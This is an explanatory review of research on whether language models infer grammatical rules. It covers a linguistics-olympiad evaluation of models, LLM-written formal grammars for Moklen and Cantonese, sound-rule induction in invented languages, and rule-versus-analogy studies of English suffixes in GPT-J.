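The jury graded the two models with the highest automatic scores, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google. It also graded two competition entries and an ensemble of four openly available models with about 30 billion weights each. For each question, the organisers chose the model answer closest to the official one as the ensemble's answer. The ensemble's score is therefore an upper limit for these four models, since a user would not know which answer to choose.

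The last row of the table is from the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Average Scores*.

| Solver | Yup'ik | Yélî Dnye | Iquito | Sakurabiat | Komnzo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 16 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 10.5 | 60.5 |
| Ensemble of four open models | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 20.3 |
| Winning competition entry | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
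| Competition entry ranked 11th | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average contestant | 7.7 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 36.9 |

The lowest gold medallist had 70 points, so Claude would have won gold and placed fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini passed the silver threshold of 58.4. Both beat the average contestant on every problem. The ensemble scored well below the 35.3 points needed for an honourable mention, which about half the contestants reached. The two competition entries would have been in the bottom 5%.

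Claude's exact place is not very reliable, because the jury graded only one solution from each system and models' answers vary between runs. But a score more than twice the contestants' average is unlikely to be luck. *The IOL-AI Challenge* notes that all earlier studies had found even the strongest models weak at such puzzles.

The competition drew 731 submissions from 46 teams. The winner used the same 14-billion-parameter model as the organisers' best baseline but raised its automatic score from 9.4 to 19.8, mainly through better settings and cleaner extraction of the answers. Fine-tuning on past puzzles did not improve results. Although reasoning models had done much better than others on earlier puzzles, asking the model to reason step by step lowered scores by about 1.6 points on average, probably because of the 30-minute limit and the difficulty of finding the answer in a long text.

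### Why automatic scores flattered the weak systems

The automatic score combines two measures that err in opposite directions:

score = √(chrF × exact match)

Claude had a chrF of 82.9 and an exact match of 68.1%, for a geometric mean of 75.1. The automatic scores ranked the five systems in the same order as the jury did, but with much smaller gaps between them.

| System | Automatic score | Jury score |
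|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| Ensemble of four open models | 33.5 | 20.3 |
| Winning competition entry | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Competition entry ranked 11th | 14.6 | 2.5 |

The organisers give two reasons why the scoring program was generous to the weaker systems. First, it ignores explanations, and these systems explained their answers poorly. The winning entry, for example, described *th* in Komnzo as a subject-marking suffix and cited *thafa*, a word that does not exist in the data. Second, the program gives partial credit for wrong answers through chrF.

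The Iquito problem shows how large that partial credit can be. In the past tense, the verb follows the subject, as in English. In the future tense, at least part of the phrase after the verb moves in front of the verb. "You will break the rope of the teacher" is *kia=paajuuyaana iiyɨɨ isikɨrɨɨ*, literally "you teacher rope will-break". All these words appear in the examples in this form, so the question tests only their order. A solver who missed the rule and wrote *kia=isikɨrɨɨ paajuuyaana iiyɨɨ* would still get a chrF of about 80. The ensemble's chrF was 83.5, with 25% of answers exactly right. Its combined score was 45.7%, while the jury gave it 4.5 points out of 20, or 22.5%.

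Missing explanations cannot be the whole reason for the difference between the automatic and jury scores. On the Yélî Dnye problem, where the jury did not mark explanations, the ensemble scored 21.2% automatically and 11.5% from the jury. Partial credit probably accounts for much of that gap, though the program also weighted the questions differently from the jury.

Strong models, however, scored lower with the program than with the jury, because only the jury gives points for a correct rule. The program also compares answers line by line, so one missing line can cause all the later answers to be marked wrong. Claude scored only 61.0 before the organisers cleaned up the format of its answers.

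### Did the models already know the languages?

No model could have memorised the answers to these problems, but unpublished problems can be about well-documented languages. Milev based the Komnzo problem on a published grammar, and a collection of Komnzo texts has been online since 2021. The International Linguistics Olympiad's *Individual Contest Problems* (2024) includes an earlier puzzle about Komnzo words for relatives, and the olympiad's *Komnzo* page links to two contestants' solutions. A model could have learned something about Komnzo from any of these sources.

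The organisers checked for such knowledge in three ways. They first looked at how much text about each language is online. Two large collections of web pages each contained less than a megabyte of documents labelled as Yup'ik or Yélî Dnye. All five languages have short articles in the English Wikipedia, and those on Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye are the most detailed. But the models did worst on Yélî Dnye and well on Sakurabiat, so the organisers concluded that web presence does not reliably predict success.

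This comparison is weak because the five problems also differ in difficulty. Comparing Claude's scores with the contestants' roughly corrects for that. Claude beat the average contestant by 10.8 points on Yup'ik, which has the most material online, but also by 10.1 points on both Sakurabiat and Komnzo, and by only 4.4 on Yélî Dnye. Knowing Yup'ik may have helped Claude a little, but it can hardly explain similar leads in languages with 13 and 250 speakers.

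For the second check, the organisers asked nine models 73 multiple-choice questions about the languages, without the puzzles. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Thirty-three questions covered background, such as where people speak the language and whether it has tones. In the other 40, the model had to pick out a real word of the language.

| Model | Background questions | Word questions | Automatic score on the olympiad |
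|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 52.5% | 75.1 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.9% | 75.0% | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.9% | 72.5% | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.9% | 67.5% | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 90.9% | 72.5% | 39.2 |
| Inkling | 84.8% | 60.0% | 34.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 90.9% | 52.5% | 28.9 |
| Command A+ | 72.7% | 37.5% | 19.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.8% | 42.5% | 10.6 |

The models clearly had some knowledge of the languages, though the word questions may exaggerate it. The options for one Komnzo question were *zsmawmk*, *shatäzw*, *tep'liuq* and *zwäsath*. A model could reject *zsmawmk* because it looks unpronounceable and *tep'liuq* because it looks like Yup'ik, without having seen any Komnzo.

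Claude had the highest olympiad score of the nine models but only the seventh-highest average on the language-knowledge questions, so greater knowledge of the languages does not explain its lead. The correlation between the two scores was 0.38, but with only nine models, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. General ability may also raise both scores.

### Removing the name of the language

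The third check comes closest to an experiment. The organisers removed the language's name and background from the problems, ran seven models (not including Gemini) three times on each version, and compared the scores. These scores differ from the earlier ones because they combine three runs and the organisers did not clean up the answers' format. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

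| Model | With name and background | Without | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.1 | 57.2 | −3.0 | −15.2 to +10.0 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 50.2 | −5.6 | −16.2 to +3.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40.2 | 39.5 | −0.7 | −16.9 to +12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.4 | 46.8 | +7.4 | −11.0 to +28.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 38.0 | 26.3 | −11.7 | −23.3 to +0.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 25.4 | 26.7 | +1.2 | −19.8 to +18.2 |
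| Command A+ | 14.0 | 8.0 | −5.9 | −18.0 to +3.3 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these changes is statistically significant, though the information may still have had an effect. Claude's interval makes a loss of more than about 15 points unlikely, so the name and background probably supplied no more than a quarter of its score. The interval is equally compatible with a gain of ten points and a loss of ten points, which is about what GPT-5 lost when Khouja and colleagues scrambled the spelling of older puzzles. The results for DeepSeek and Nemotron are too uncertain to rule out large effects in either direction.

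Averaging over the models gives more precise results for each language. The only clear effect in the whole test was on the Yélî Dnye problem, where the average score fell by 5.8 points, from 21.0 to 15.2 (interval −9.9 to −1.9), and six of the seven models did worse. The average score on the Komnzo problem fell by 3.8 points (interval −10.9 to +4.0), and scores for the other three languages changed by one point or less.

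The Yélî Dnye result probably has little to do with recall, because the language's name is part of the puzzle. One question asks for the meaning of *nkéli dnye*. The examples connect *nkéli* with ships and foreigners, and the language's name suggests that *dnye* means "language". The background note adds that the region was under British and later Australian rule, which points to the answer, "English language". Another question asks for the name of Rossel Island, where people speak Yélî Dnye. The International Linguistics Olympiad's *Individual Contest Solutions* (2026) gives the answer as *Yélî*. The problem has four automatically scored parts, and each of these questions is one of seven items in its part. Missing both could lower exact match on this problem by about seven points, enough to explain the whole drop.

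Removing the name also does not stop a model that knows Yup'ik words from recognising them. Scrambling the spelling would have made this much harder, but the organisers did not combine the two methods. Their conclusion that prior knowledge did not determine success is reasonable, especially given Claude's modest performance on the multiple-choice questions, but the evidence does not rule out that prior knowledge helped.

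Models can also draw on general knowledge of linguistics. One of the two medal-level models described Yup'ik stress in terms of "iambic feet", a technical term for pairs of syllables with the stress on the second, while the official solution needs only school vocabulary. The open models' written reasoning on Sakurabiat often mentioned how related Tupian languages name family members. Such knowledge acts as a prior that favours some rules over others, which is different from recalling the answer. It may also mislead, as when models looked to Austronesian languages for help with Yélî Dnye, which may have no related languages.

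### What the jury noticed in the explanations

The jurors found that students usually build one compact analysis for a whole problem, whereas the models tended to reason from one question to the next. Gemini did this with a problem on Yélî Dnye, a language in which doubling the name of a thing gives the word for its colour. *Kpêdê* is a nut that turns black when roasted, and *kpêdêkpêdê* means "black". *Kpaapî* is a white cockatoo, and *kpaapîkpaapî* means "white". In its explanations for the earlier questions, Gemini reversed the rule and derived the names of things by doubling colour words. When the final question asked how the language expresses colours, Gemini gave the correct rule and added that other colours are expressed as comparisons, such as "like fresh tree leaves" for green.

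Gemini could evidently find the rule, but it did not apply it throughout the problem. The prompting may be partly responsible. The organisers asked each question separately and requested a new explanation every time, while a student works on all the questions together and can go back to correct an earlier answer.

Other explanations were more complicated than necessary. In the Komnzo words *nznästh*, "they called us", and *zwäsath*, "they called me", the root for "call" is just *-s-*. Gemini's explanation gave the root as *-näs-* and added a special rule that removes the *n* after *w*. This fits both words, but it leaves only *nz-* to mean "us". Applied consistently, it would give *nzewafath* for "They met us a week ago", where the official answer is *nznewafath*. The special rule was needed only to make the wrong root fit. Comparing more words would have shown the mistake, since another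 question in the same problem contains *nznäbrimth*, "you returned us yesterday", in which *nzn-* comes before a different root.

None of the graded systems identified the suffix *-a-*, which marks events of a week ago, though some students did. Claude nevertheless scored 16 out of 20 on the Komnzo problem. The endings in the data show how a solver can do well without this suffix:

| Subject | Now or yesterday | A week ago |
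|---|---|---|
| I | *-é* | *-a* |
| we | *-e* | *-ake* |
| you or they | *-th* | *-ath* |

The official solution adds *-a-* before the endings in the middle column and then needs two adjustments, because *-a-* plus *-é* becomes *-a*, and *-a-* plus *-e* becomes *-ake*. But a solver could get every ending right by learning the six as a list, since all six occur in the examples and no question requires any other.

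The organisers suggest that the missing suffix may reflect a difficulty in generalising from sparse data, but the data give little reason to prefer the general rule. It needs one suffix, three endings and two adjustments, which is no shorter than a list of six endings. The rule would be more useful for a subject outside the problem, such as singular "you", because a solver who had seen only its "yesterday" ending could try to predict the other one. The omission is also slight evidence against recall, since a model that remembered the published grammar would probably have named the suffix.

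The weaker models also did better at translating into English than out of it. The ten best competition entries scored highest on translating Komnzo into English, but none of them produced a correct Komnzo verb. To translate *kayé thefafé* as "I held them yesterday", a solver can take "yesterday" from *kayé*, "held" from *-faf-* and "I" from the ending, and ignore the vowel before the root. To write *zwefafth*, it has to choose the right form of every part. These entries had apparently learned what some of the parts mean without learning the rules for choosing between their forms. GPT-4o-mini likewise did better at translating the enciphered languages into English than at writing them.

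The larger models also did poorly when writing Komnzo, with an average automatic score of about 28.5%. But the commercial models also did badly when translating from Komnzo, while several open models did well. The jury gave Claude 16 points, which suggests that the automatic scoring was partly to blame. Most of the Komnzo sentences have two correct translations because the same verb forms are used for "you" and "them", and the program could easily have marked an unexpected layout as wrong.

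The models' explanations may not describe how they reached their answers. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so a model could have answered by analogy and then written a rule that fit. Models also give correct answers with wrong rules in other kinds of puzzle. But Claude earned 69 of the 80 points on the four problems where the jury marked explanations, which suggests that it stated most of the problems' rules correctly. That is strong evidence of rule induction, even if Claude did not always use those rules to reach its answers. Giving the models each problem in a single prompt, with one explanation for all its questions, would be a fairer test of whether they can find a consistent set of rules.

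## Writing a grammar from raw sentences and word lists

The olympiad jury gave points for stating rules, but the puzzle writers had picked sentences that let solvers find those rules. A linguist describing a previously undescribed language has to write a grammar from a word list and whatever sentences speakers produced, without knowing how many rules there are. Several researchers have given language models versions of this task.

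### A formal grammar for Moklen

Moklen is an Austronesian language of southern Thailand with fewer than 1,000 speakers, most of them over 50. Linguists began to document it thoroughly only in late 2017, and almost no Moklen is online. In *Can LLMs Help Create Grammar?*, Spencer and Kongborrirak (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a dictionary of about 1,000 words and a small collection of sentences, mainly from field notes. The model had to write a grammar for the Xerox Linguistic Environment (XLE), a program that analyses sentences using rules supplied by a linguist.

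An XLE grammar has two parts. The first contains rules for combining words into phrases, such as this one, simplified from an English sample in some of the prompts:

VP --> V (NP: (^ OBJ)=!)

It means that a verb phrase (VP) consists of a verb (V) and an optional noun phrase (NP), which is the verb's object. The second part contains lexical entries, which give each word's part of speech and other properties.

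The researchers did some of the analysis before the model saw the sentences. A program split each sentence into dictionary words, always taking the longest match, so that *maklaw*, "to speak", did not become *ma*, "horse", and *klaw*, "to speak". It then added each word's English meaning and part of speech from the dictionary, and listed the meanings in Moklen word order. One sentence became "evening this I do curry fish sea-bass white", which means "I am making a white sea bass curry this evening". A model can infer from such strings that "this" and "white" follow the nouns they describe. In the set-up the researchers used to assess the rules, the model first described the language in ordinary English and then wrote the XLE rules.

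Nobody had written an XLE grammar of Moklen before, so Spencer and Kongborrirak wrote one for comparison. They describe the quality of the model's rules but don't score it. The model found the basic word order, the common parts of speech and the way Moklen gives prominence to a topic. It also added determiners, the class of words that includes "the" and "a", although Moklen has no equivalent. The researchers attribute this error to the model's mostly English training. The XLE documentation in the prompt may have contributed too, if its examples are in English.

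They did score lexical entries. The model wrote entries for 100 dictionary words that do not occur in the sentences, and 86 were accurate. The entry for *data* was incomplete because it gave the meaning "on" but not "the top part". The score is weak evidence of rule induction because the dictionary already supplied the meanings and parts of speech, so the model mostly had to convert them into XLE's notation.

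Translation scores improved a good deal when the prompt included a grammar written by the researchers. The best BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts, rose from 0.50 to 0.71. The model didn't write this grammar, so the improvement isn't evidence of how good the model's own grammar was. The scores also look unreliable. Before the grammar was added, about half of the 49 versions of the prompt had exactly the same chrF score, 19.8641, though their other scores differed. That is very unlikely for averages over 40 sentences and suggests a mistake in the calculation.

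### What could the model have written without any data?

Spencer and Kongborrirak controlled for prior knowledge by asking the model to translate Moklen sentences after telling it only where people speak the language. The model's BERTScore was 0.13, compared with 0.37 when it also had the dictionary. They took the low score as confirmation that the model had learned no Moklen in pretraining.

The control shows that the model knew few Moklen words, but the main task was to write a grammar, which requires much less prior knowledge of the language. Moklen uses subject-verb-object order, as English does, and its words do not change form. A model that knew only that the language comes from southern Thailand might well guess both facts. A better control would have been to ask for a grammar of Moklen without supplying any data and count how many of its rules were right. The model clearly drew on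 other languages at times, since it mistook some Thai words for Moklen ones, which are written in the same script.

Yang, Hammerly and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists*. Their agent, a language model that can search and count in a collection of texts, answered the Grambank database's questions about 25 languages, including Kalamang and Komnzo. It had the prose of a published grammar, the glossed examples from that grammar, or both. The researchers also asked the models the same questions with no material.

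Every model did better with the glossed examples than with nothing, so the models learned something about the grammar from the examples. They did better still with the prose. The best result with the prose was 70.7 on weighted F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. Always giving the most common answer among the world's languages scores 62.5, which is not far below that, so prior knowledge is evidently enough to do fairly well on such questions.

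In the Kalamang ablation, by contrast, examples were more useful than explanations. The difference makes sense because a translator needs words, while Grambank's questions are about the grammar itself. Explanations also have an advantage on those questions because Grambank's coders work from published grammars, which often state the answer outright.

Yang and colleagues also gave the agent false generalisations about languages, made by reversing or negating well-known true ones. Gemma 4 31B found support for them in an average of 1.13 languages out of ten when it used only glossed examples, and 0.07 when it used only the prose. Some of the agent's mistakes came from misreading the glosses. In Chácobo, a language of Bolivia, it mistook an ending that marks the subject noun of a transitive verb for a prefix on the verb. Sentences without glosses would presumably have been harder still.

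### Sound rules in 30 invented languages

*Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, 2023) used invented languages to test whether models can analyse language as linguists do. The latest version, from February 2025, includes o1.

They made 30 small languages of 40 words each. Each language has one hidden sound rule, such as "vowels become nasal after nasal consonants". The prompt listed the words and the sounds to look at, and asked for a rule in the form

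A → B / C _ D

which means that sound A becomes B when it stands between C and D. Here are the ten words the paper prints from one of the languages. The sounds to look at were fricatives, which are consonants made with a hissing or rubbing noise, and their doubled versions. Among them are *ʃ* (as in "ship"), *ʒ* (as in "measure"), *x* (as in Scottish "loch") and *ɣ*, its voiced counterpart.

| Word | Single fricatives | Doubled fricatives |
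|---|---|---|
| *kurx* | *x*, after a consonant at the end | |
| *abɣa* | *ɣ*, between a consonant and a vowel | |
| *ahtapo* | *h*, between a vowel and a consonant | |
| *affo* | | *ff*, between vowels |
| *uvvilis* | *s*, after a vowel at the end | *vv*, between vowels |
| *pozzija* | | *zz*, between vowels |
| *wiʃʃit* | | *ʃʃ*, between vowels |
| *voluʒʒip* | *v*, before a vowel at the start | *ʒʒ*, between vowels |
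| *amessi* | | *ss*, between vowels |
| *hao* | *h*, before a vowel at the start | |

Every doubled fricative comes before a vowel, but so do the single ones in *abɣa* and *hao*, so a following vowel is not enough. A preceding vowel is not enough either, because the *h* in *ahtapo* and the last *s* in *uvvilis* are single. Doubling needs a vowel on both sides. Other consonants do not double there, as the *p* in *ahtapo* and the *m* in *amessi* show. The rule is therefore

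fricative → doubled fricative / vowel _ vowel

The solver also has to generalise from individual sounds to a class. These ten words show doubling for only six fricatives, and a list of those six would fit the words as well as a rule for all fricatives. The rule could also run in the other direction, with all fricatives basically long and shortened except between vowels. To decide, a linguist would compare two forms of the same word, such as one with an ending and one without, but these lists contain no such pairs.

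o1 gave the rule above. GPT-4 wrote that fricatives double before unstressed vowels, though the data do not mark stress. Llama 3.1, in its largest version, had them double before any vowel. GPT-3.5 gave seven unrelated rules, one of which turned *s* into *ʃ* between vowels.

Three graduate students in linguistics marked the input (A), the output (B) and the environment (C and D) of every answer separately as right or wrong, and the majority decided each mark. GPT-4, Llama and o1 all scored about 68% on inputs and outputs, which the list of sounds in the prompt partly revealed. The environment was much harder. o1 got it right in 19 of the 30 languages, and no other model did so in more than four.

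The researchers conclude that memorisation cannot explain most of o1's success. This is convincing for the words, but some of the rules are common in real languages. If *b*, *d* and *g* are listed with *p*, *t* and *k*, a model might guess that consonants lose their voicing at the end of a word, as in German, without using the words themselves. The earlier models had the same hints and mostly failed, so guessing was not easy, though o1 may also be better at guessing. Its success with fricative doubling is better evidence, because Beguš and colleagues consider that rule unnatural and say linguists rarely or never discuss rules like it. Comparing o1's scores on the natural and unnatural rules would help separate inference from guessing. With 30 languages and one attempt at each, its true success rate could be from about 45% to 78%.

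The paper's other tests used new English sentences. In one, models had to draw a diagram showing how a word such as "when" moves to the front of a question. o1 scored 93%, and the others scored no more than 27%. These tests show that o1 could apply a known theory to a language it knew well, which doesn't require it to infer new rules.

### Rules for parsing

If a model has found a useful rule, the rule should help it with new sentences. *LLM Dependency Parsing with Symbolic Rules* (Ginn and Palmer, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on dependency parsing in eight languages, including Bambara, Yoruba and Cantonese. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on and labels the relation. In "The dog chases the cat", "dog" depends on "chases" as its subject, and the first "the" depends on "dog".

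The first prompt gave GPT-4o five sentences that already had these links, chosen for their similarity to the sentence it would have to parse. GPT-4o sorted the words into classes and wrote rules such as "Verb -> Noun (nsubj)", meaning that a noun can depend on a verb as its subject. A second prompt contained the rules, the new sentence and zero, three or five examples.

The rules clearly improved parsing when the second prompt had no examples. They helped less with three examples and not at all with five. This is not very surprising, since the model had written the rules from five similar examples, so the rules could add little to the examples in the prompt. Ginn and Palmer point out that the rules gave much the same benefit as the examples in far less text, which suggests the rules captured the relevant information.

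But a simple list gave slightly better results than the rules. For each word, it recorded which words it had depended on and in what relation, for instance that "the" had depended on "dog" and "cat". It contained no word classes or general rules. The comparison favours the list somewhat, because the researchers compiled it from all the training sentences, between 182 and 6,352 per language. The result still shows that better parsing is not in itself evidence of a general rule.

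Some of the rules were also too vague. In a Bambara sentence beginning *n na kònò*, the particle *na* belongs to the pronoun *n* before it. GPT-4o had correctly written that particles can depend on pronouns or nouns, but its rules did not mention word order, so they also allowed its mistake of linking *na* to the noun *kònò*. In another sentence, it did not identify *ye* as the main verb because *ye* had previously appeared only as an auxiliary and the model had put auxiliaries in a separate class.

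Even with five examples and the list, GPT-4o was much less accurate in most of the languages than UDPipe, a conventional parser trained on each language's data. In Bambara, GPT-4o got both the link and the label right for 62% of words, compared with 90% for UDPipe.

### Grammars that a program can run

Mistakes in a rule are easier to see when a program applies it, because a program applies only what is written, while a person tends to fill in what the rule's author left vague. Suppose someone rewrites the ten words above with single fricatives and has a program double the fricatives according to each model's rule. Llama's rule gets seven of the ten words right and three wrong (*abɣɣa*, *vvoluʒʒip* and *hhao*). o1's rule gets all ten right. The two rules sound equally plausible in English, and a hurried reader might accept either.

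Having a program apply a written grammar to new sentences also tests the grammar separately from the model that wrote it, because the model can no longer use memory or analogy to help. Researchers use the same method for grid puzzles, running the rules that models write.

The test has to include incorrect sentences as well as correct ones, because a grammar that allows words in any order accepts every correct sentence, and a list of known sentences rejects every incorrect one. To accept correct sentences and reject incorrect ones that the model has not seen, a grammar has to come close to the real rules. Even then, the model may have recalled those rules from a published grammar. A model may also understand a pattern but fail the test because it makes mistakes in the notation.

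Spencer and Kongborrirak wrote their Moklen grammar in a form that a program can run, but according to Lam (2026), in *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?*, they did not systematically check whether the model's grammars could parse sentences. Lam did this for Cantonese with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. Every prompt included a small English grammar to show the notation. Some prompts added only the Cantonese sentences, while others provided the correct analysis of each sentence, so the model only had to write rules that would produce it. Lam then rated the analyses that the models' grammars produced.

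| Material for the model | Model | Fully correct | Right structure, some wrong details | Partly correct | Unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 14% | 30% | 52% |
| One sentence | GPT-5.4 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 34% |
| Correct analysis of one sentence | GPT-5.4 | 30% | 36% | 26% | 8% |
| Three sentences | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Correct analyses of three sentences | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

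When GPT-5.4 worked from a single sentence, 84% of its rules were well formed, but only 20% of its grammars gave a fully correct analysis. The models' grammars averaged about 16 rules. If each rule independently had an 84% chance of being right, only about 6% of grammars of that size would have no mistakes. Similarly, a Moklen grammar with 86 good entries out of 100 could still fail on most sentences.

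The models mainly struggled to make the rules work together. In Cantonese, the object in "The farmer cut the tree down" can come after the verb or, with the marker *zoeng*, before it. Lam's own grammar connects the two patterns with a single rule. The models sometimes analysed the second pattern correctly, but neither used such a rule effectively. The models likewise missed the shared suffix in the olympiad problem on Komnzo.

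gpt-oss-120b was also better at analysing sentences than at writing grammars from them. In *Grammar Engineering Meets LLMs* (2026), an earlier study by Lam and Elaine Uí Dhonnchadha, the model analysed Cantonese sentences without writing a grammar. Lam reports that about 70% of its analyses captured the key relations between the verb and the other parts of the sentence. When the same model wrote grammars from sentences, more than half of the grammars gave unrecognisable results.

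Lam's experiment shows little about how models handle unfamiliar languages, because both models had probably seen plenty of Cantonese. Knowing the language was evidently not enough to write a good grammar, since GPT-5.4 did only slightly better in English, with an average rating of 2.54 out of 4 for grammars written from one sentence, against 2.26 in Cantonese. Lam also rated the grammars on the sentences they were written for, so even one rated fully correct might fail on new sentences. On the other hand, the models had one attempt and no error messages from XLE, whereas a human grammar writer would run the program, see what failed and revise the rules.

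*GlossoGen* (2026), which studies codes that AI agents invent to communicate with each other, does include such a cycle. GPT-5.5 writes a grammar that pairs the messages with their meanings, then repairs it using messages that the grammar cannot parse. The codes are new, so the model cannot recall them, but it sees the agents' private discussions, which may state some of the conventions. And if the only check is whether messages parse, the model can pass it by making the grammar too permissive.

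The agent in *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) revises its grammar until it accepts a set of valid examples and rejects a set of invalid ones, or until the agent runs out of resources. Its grammars matched or outperformed one that professionals maintain. But they were for specialised computer languages, which are far more regular than human ones, and the agent could read their documentation.

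*Formal Grammar Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Large Language Models* (Voloshina, 2026) describes a project at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, running until February 2027, that plans to use a similar cycle for human languages with little text. A model will be given a few examples of a construction and write a rule for it as a small program. A compiler will check that the program runs and reproduces the examples, and the model will use the result to correct its reasoning. A program that only stored the examples would also pass this check, so the results will mean more if the researchers also test the rules on sentences the model has not seen.

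## Rule or analogy in the endings and articles models choose

Most of the experiments so far used languages that the models hardly knew. The same models rarely make grammatical mistakes in English or German, but this fluency has the same two possible explanations. A model that turns *available* into *availability* may be applying a general rule about adjectives in *-able*, or it may be imitating similar nouns in its training data. Linguists have long disagreed about which of these methods people use.

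### One adjective, two predictions

English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* and *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity*, those in *-ish* take *-ness*, and those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary between the two.

A rule model assigns an ending by the class of the word. The Minimal Generalization Learner, a program of this kind, compares known pairs of words to form increasingly general rules. It rates each rule by the share of matching words that follow it, adjusted for small samples, and applies the highest-rated rule that fits the new word.

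An exemplar model has no rules. It stores the known words, and each one votes for its own ending. The votes of similar words count for more, as in this simple version:

score(ending) = Σ n × e^(−d)

The sum covers all stored nouns with that ending. The distance *d* measures how much the new adjective differs from the one the stored noun is formed from, and *n* is the stored noun's weight. The model counts distinct words if *n* is always 1, and occurrences if *n* is the number of times the noun appeared in training.

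*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses the made-up adjective *pepulative*. The study's rule model gives it *-ity* because it learned a reliable rule that adjectives ending in *-tive* take *-ity*. But *pepulative* closely resembles *manipulative*, which usually takes *-ness*. The training text used in the study contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* 26 times.

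Suppose an exemplar model places *manipulative* at a distance of 1. It also stores 20 other nouns in *-ity*, each with 100 occurrences, whose adjectives are at a distance of 4. (The distances and the 20 nouns are invented.) Since e^(−1) is about 0.368 and e^(−4) about 0.0183, the scores are:

| What the model counts | *-ity* | *-ness* |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 0.368 + 20 × 0.0183 = 0.73 | 0.37 |
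| Occurrences | 26 × 0.368 + 2,000 × 0.0183 = 46 | 1,544 × 0.368 = 568 |

Counting distinct words gives *-ity*, the same answer as the rule. Counting occurrences gives *-ness*, because one frequent and very similar word outweighs 20 less similar ones. For *pepulative*, the study's full exemplar models likewise predicted *-ity* when they counted distinct words and *-ness* when they counted occurrences.

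### GPT-J and 200 made-up adjectives

Hofmann and colleagues tested which theory better predicts a language model's choices. They used GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, because its training text is public. They fitted rule and exemplar models to the adjectives and nouns in that text. They then made up adjectives such as *tegornable* and *friquish*, 50 for each of four endings, and checked that neither the adjectives nor the two nouns each could form occurred in the text. For each adjective, they compared the probabilities GPT-J gave the two nouns, using 12 prompts.

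The table shows how often each theory predicted GPT-J's choice.

| Adjective ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Exemplars, distinct words | Exemplars, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The rule and analogy theories make identical predictions for the regular endings, so those endings can't distinguish between them. Any test on regular grammar has the same problem, however well the language model does. For the two variable endings, the exemplar model that counts occurrences fits best, and the researchers conclude that GPT-J works by analogy.

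The margin is smaller than that conclusion suggests. The better exemplar model leads the better rule model by 4.6 points on *-ous*, which is statistically significant, but by only 2.6 points on *-ive*, which is not. The other exemplar model did worst on both endings, so counting occurrences seems to matter at least as much as using analogy. Even the best model failed to predict about 30% of GPT-J's choices, while random guessing would miss half.

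### Does storing a word rule out having a rule?

GPT-J might still use rules for the regular endings and analogy for the others. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which only one of the two possible nouns occurs in GPT-J's training text, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun. If a rule produces every noun in *-ishness*, this preference should not depend on how often GPT-J has seen a particular one.

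GPT-J was more confident about nouns with over 100 occurrences than about those with ten or fewer, for all ten adjective endings in this test and with every prompt. The difference was largest for endings that can take either *-ity* or *-ness*. The researchers conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of the endings.

The result is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual nouns, but the model could also have a rule that would produce the same nouns. So the argument works only against theories in which regular forms are never stored.

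Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, found both kinds of information in six models with up to 1.4 billion weights. They split the models' representations of words such as *walk*, which can be a noun or a verb, into a part for the word, a part for its class, and a part specific to the combination, such as *walk* as a verb. Leaving aside variation due to the surrounding sentence, the word accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation, the class for 4% to 8%, and the combination for 10% to 24%.

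They also trained small networks on artificial languages in which the combination carried no information of its own. Many of the networks still developed a small part specific to the combination. Word-specific storage can therefore arise even where general patterns suffice, so finding it does not show that a model lacks the general pattern.

The order in which a model learns might be better evidence. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2, a small early model, through its training. Its predictions began to separate verbs of motion like *go* from verbs like *give* about 50 training steps before they began to separate verbs within each class. Jian and Manning concluded that abstraction comes first.

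But Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, found the same order in simulated learners that memorised each verb separately and could not generalise. In one version, class differences appeared first in 85% of runs. Differences between classes can be easier to detect than differences within them, even for a learner with no concept of a class.

### People use analogy too

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the made-up adjectives. They compared the more popular noun for each adjective with the theories' predictions and the choices of two language models.

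| Adjective ending | Rules, distinct words | Exemplars, distinct words | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
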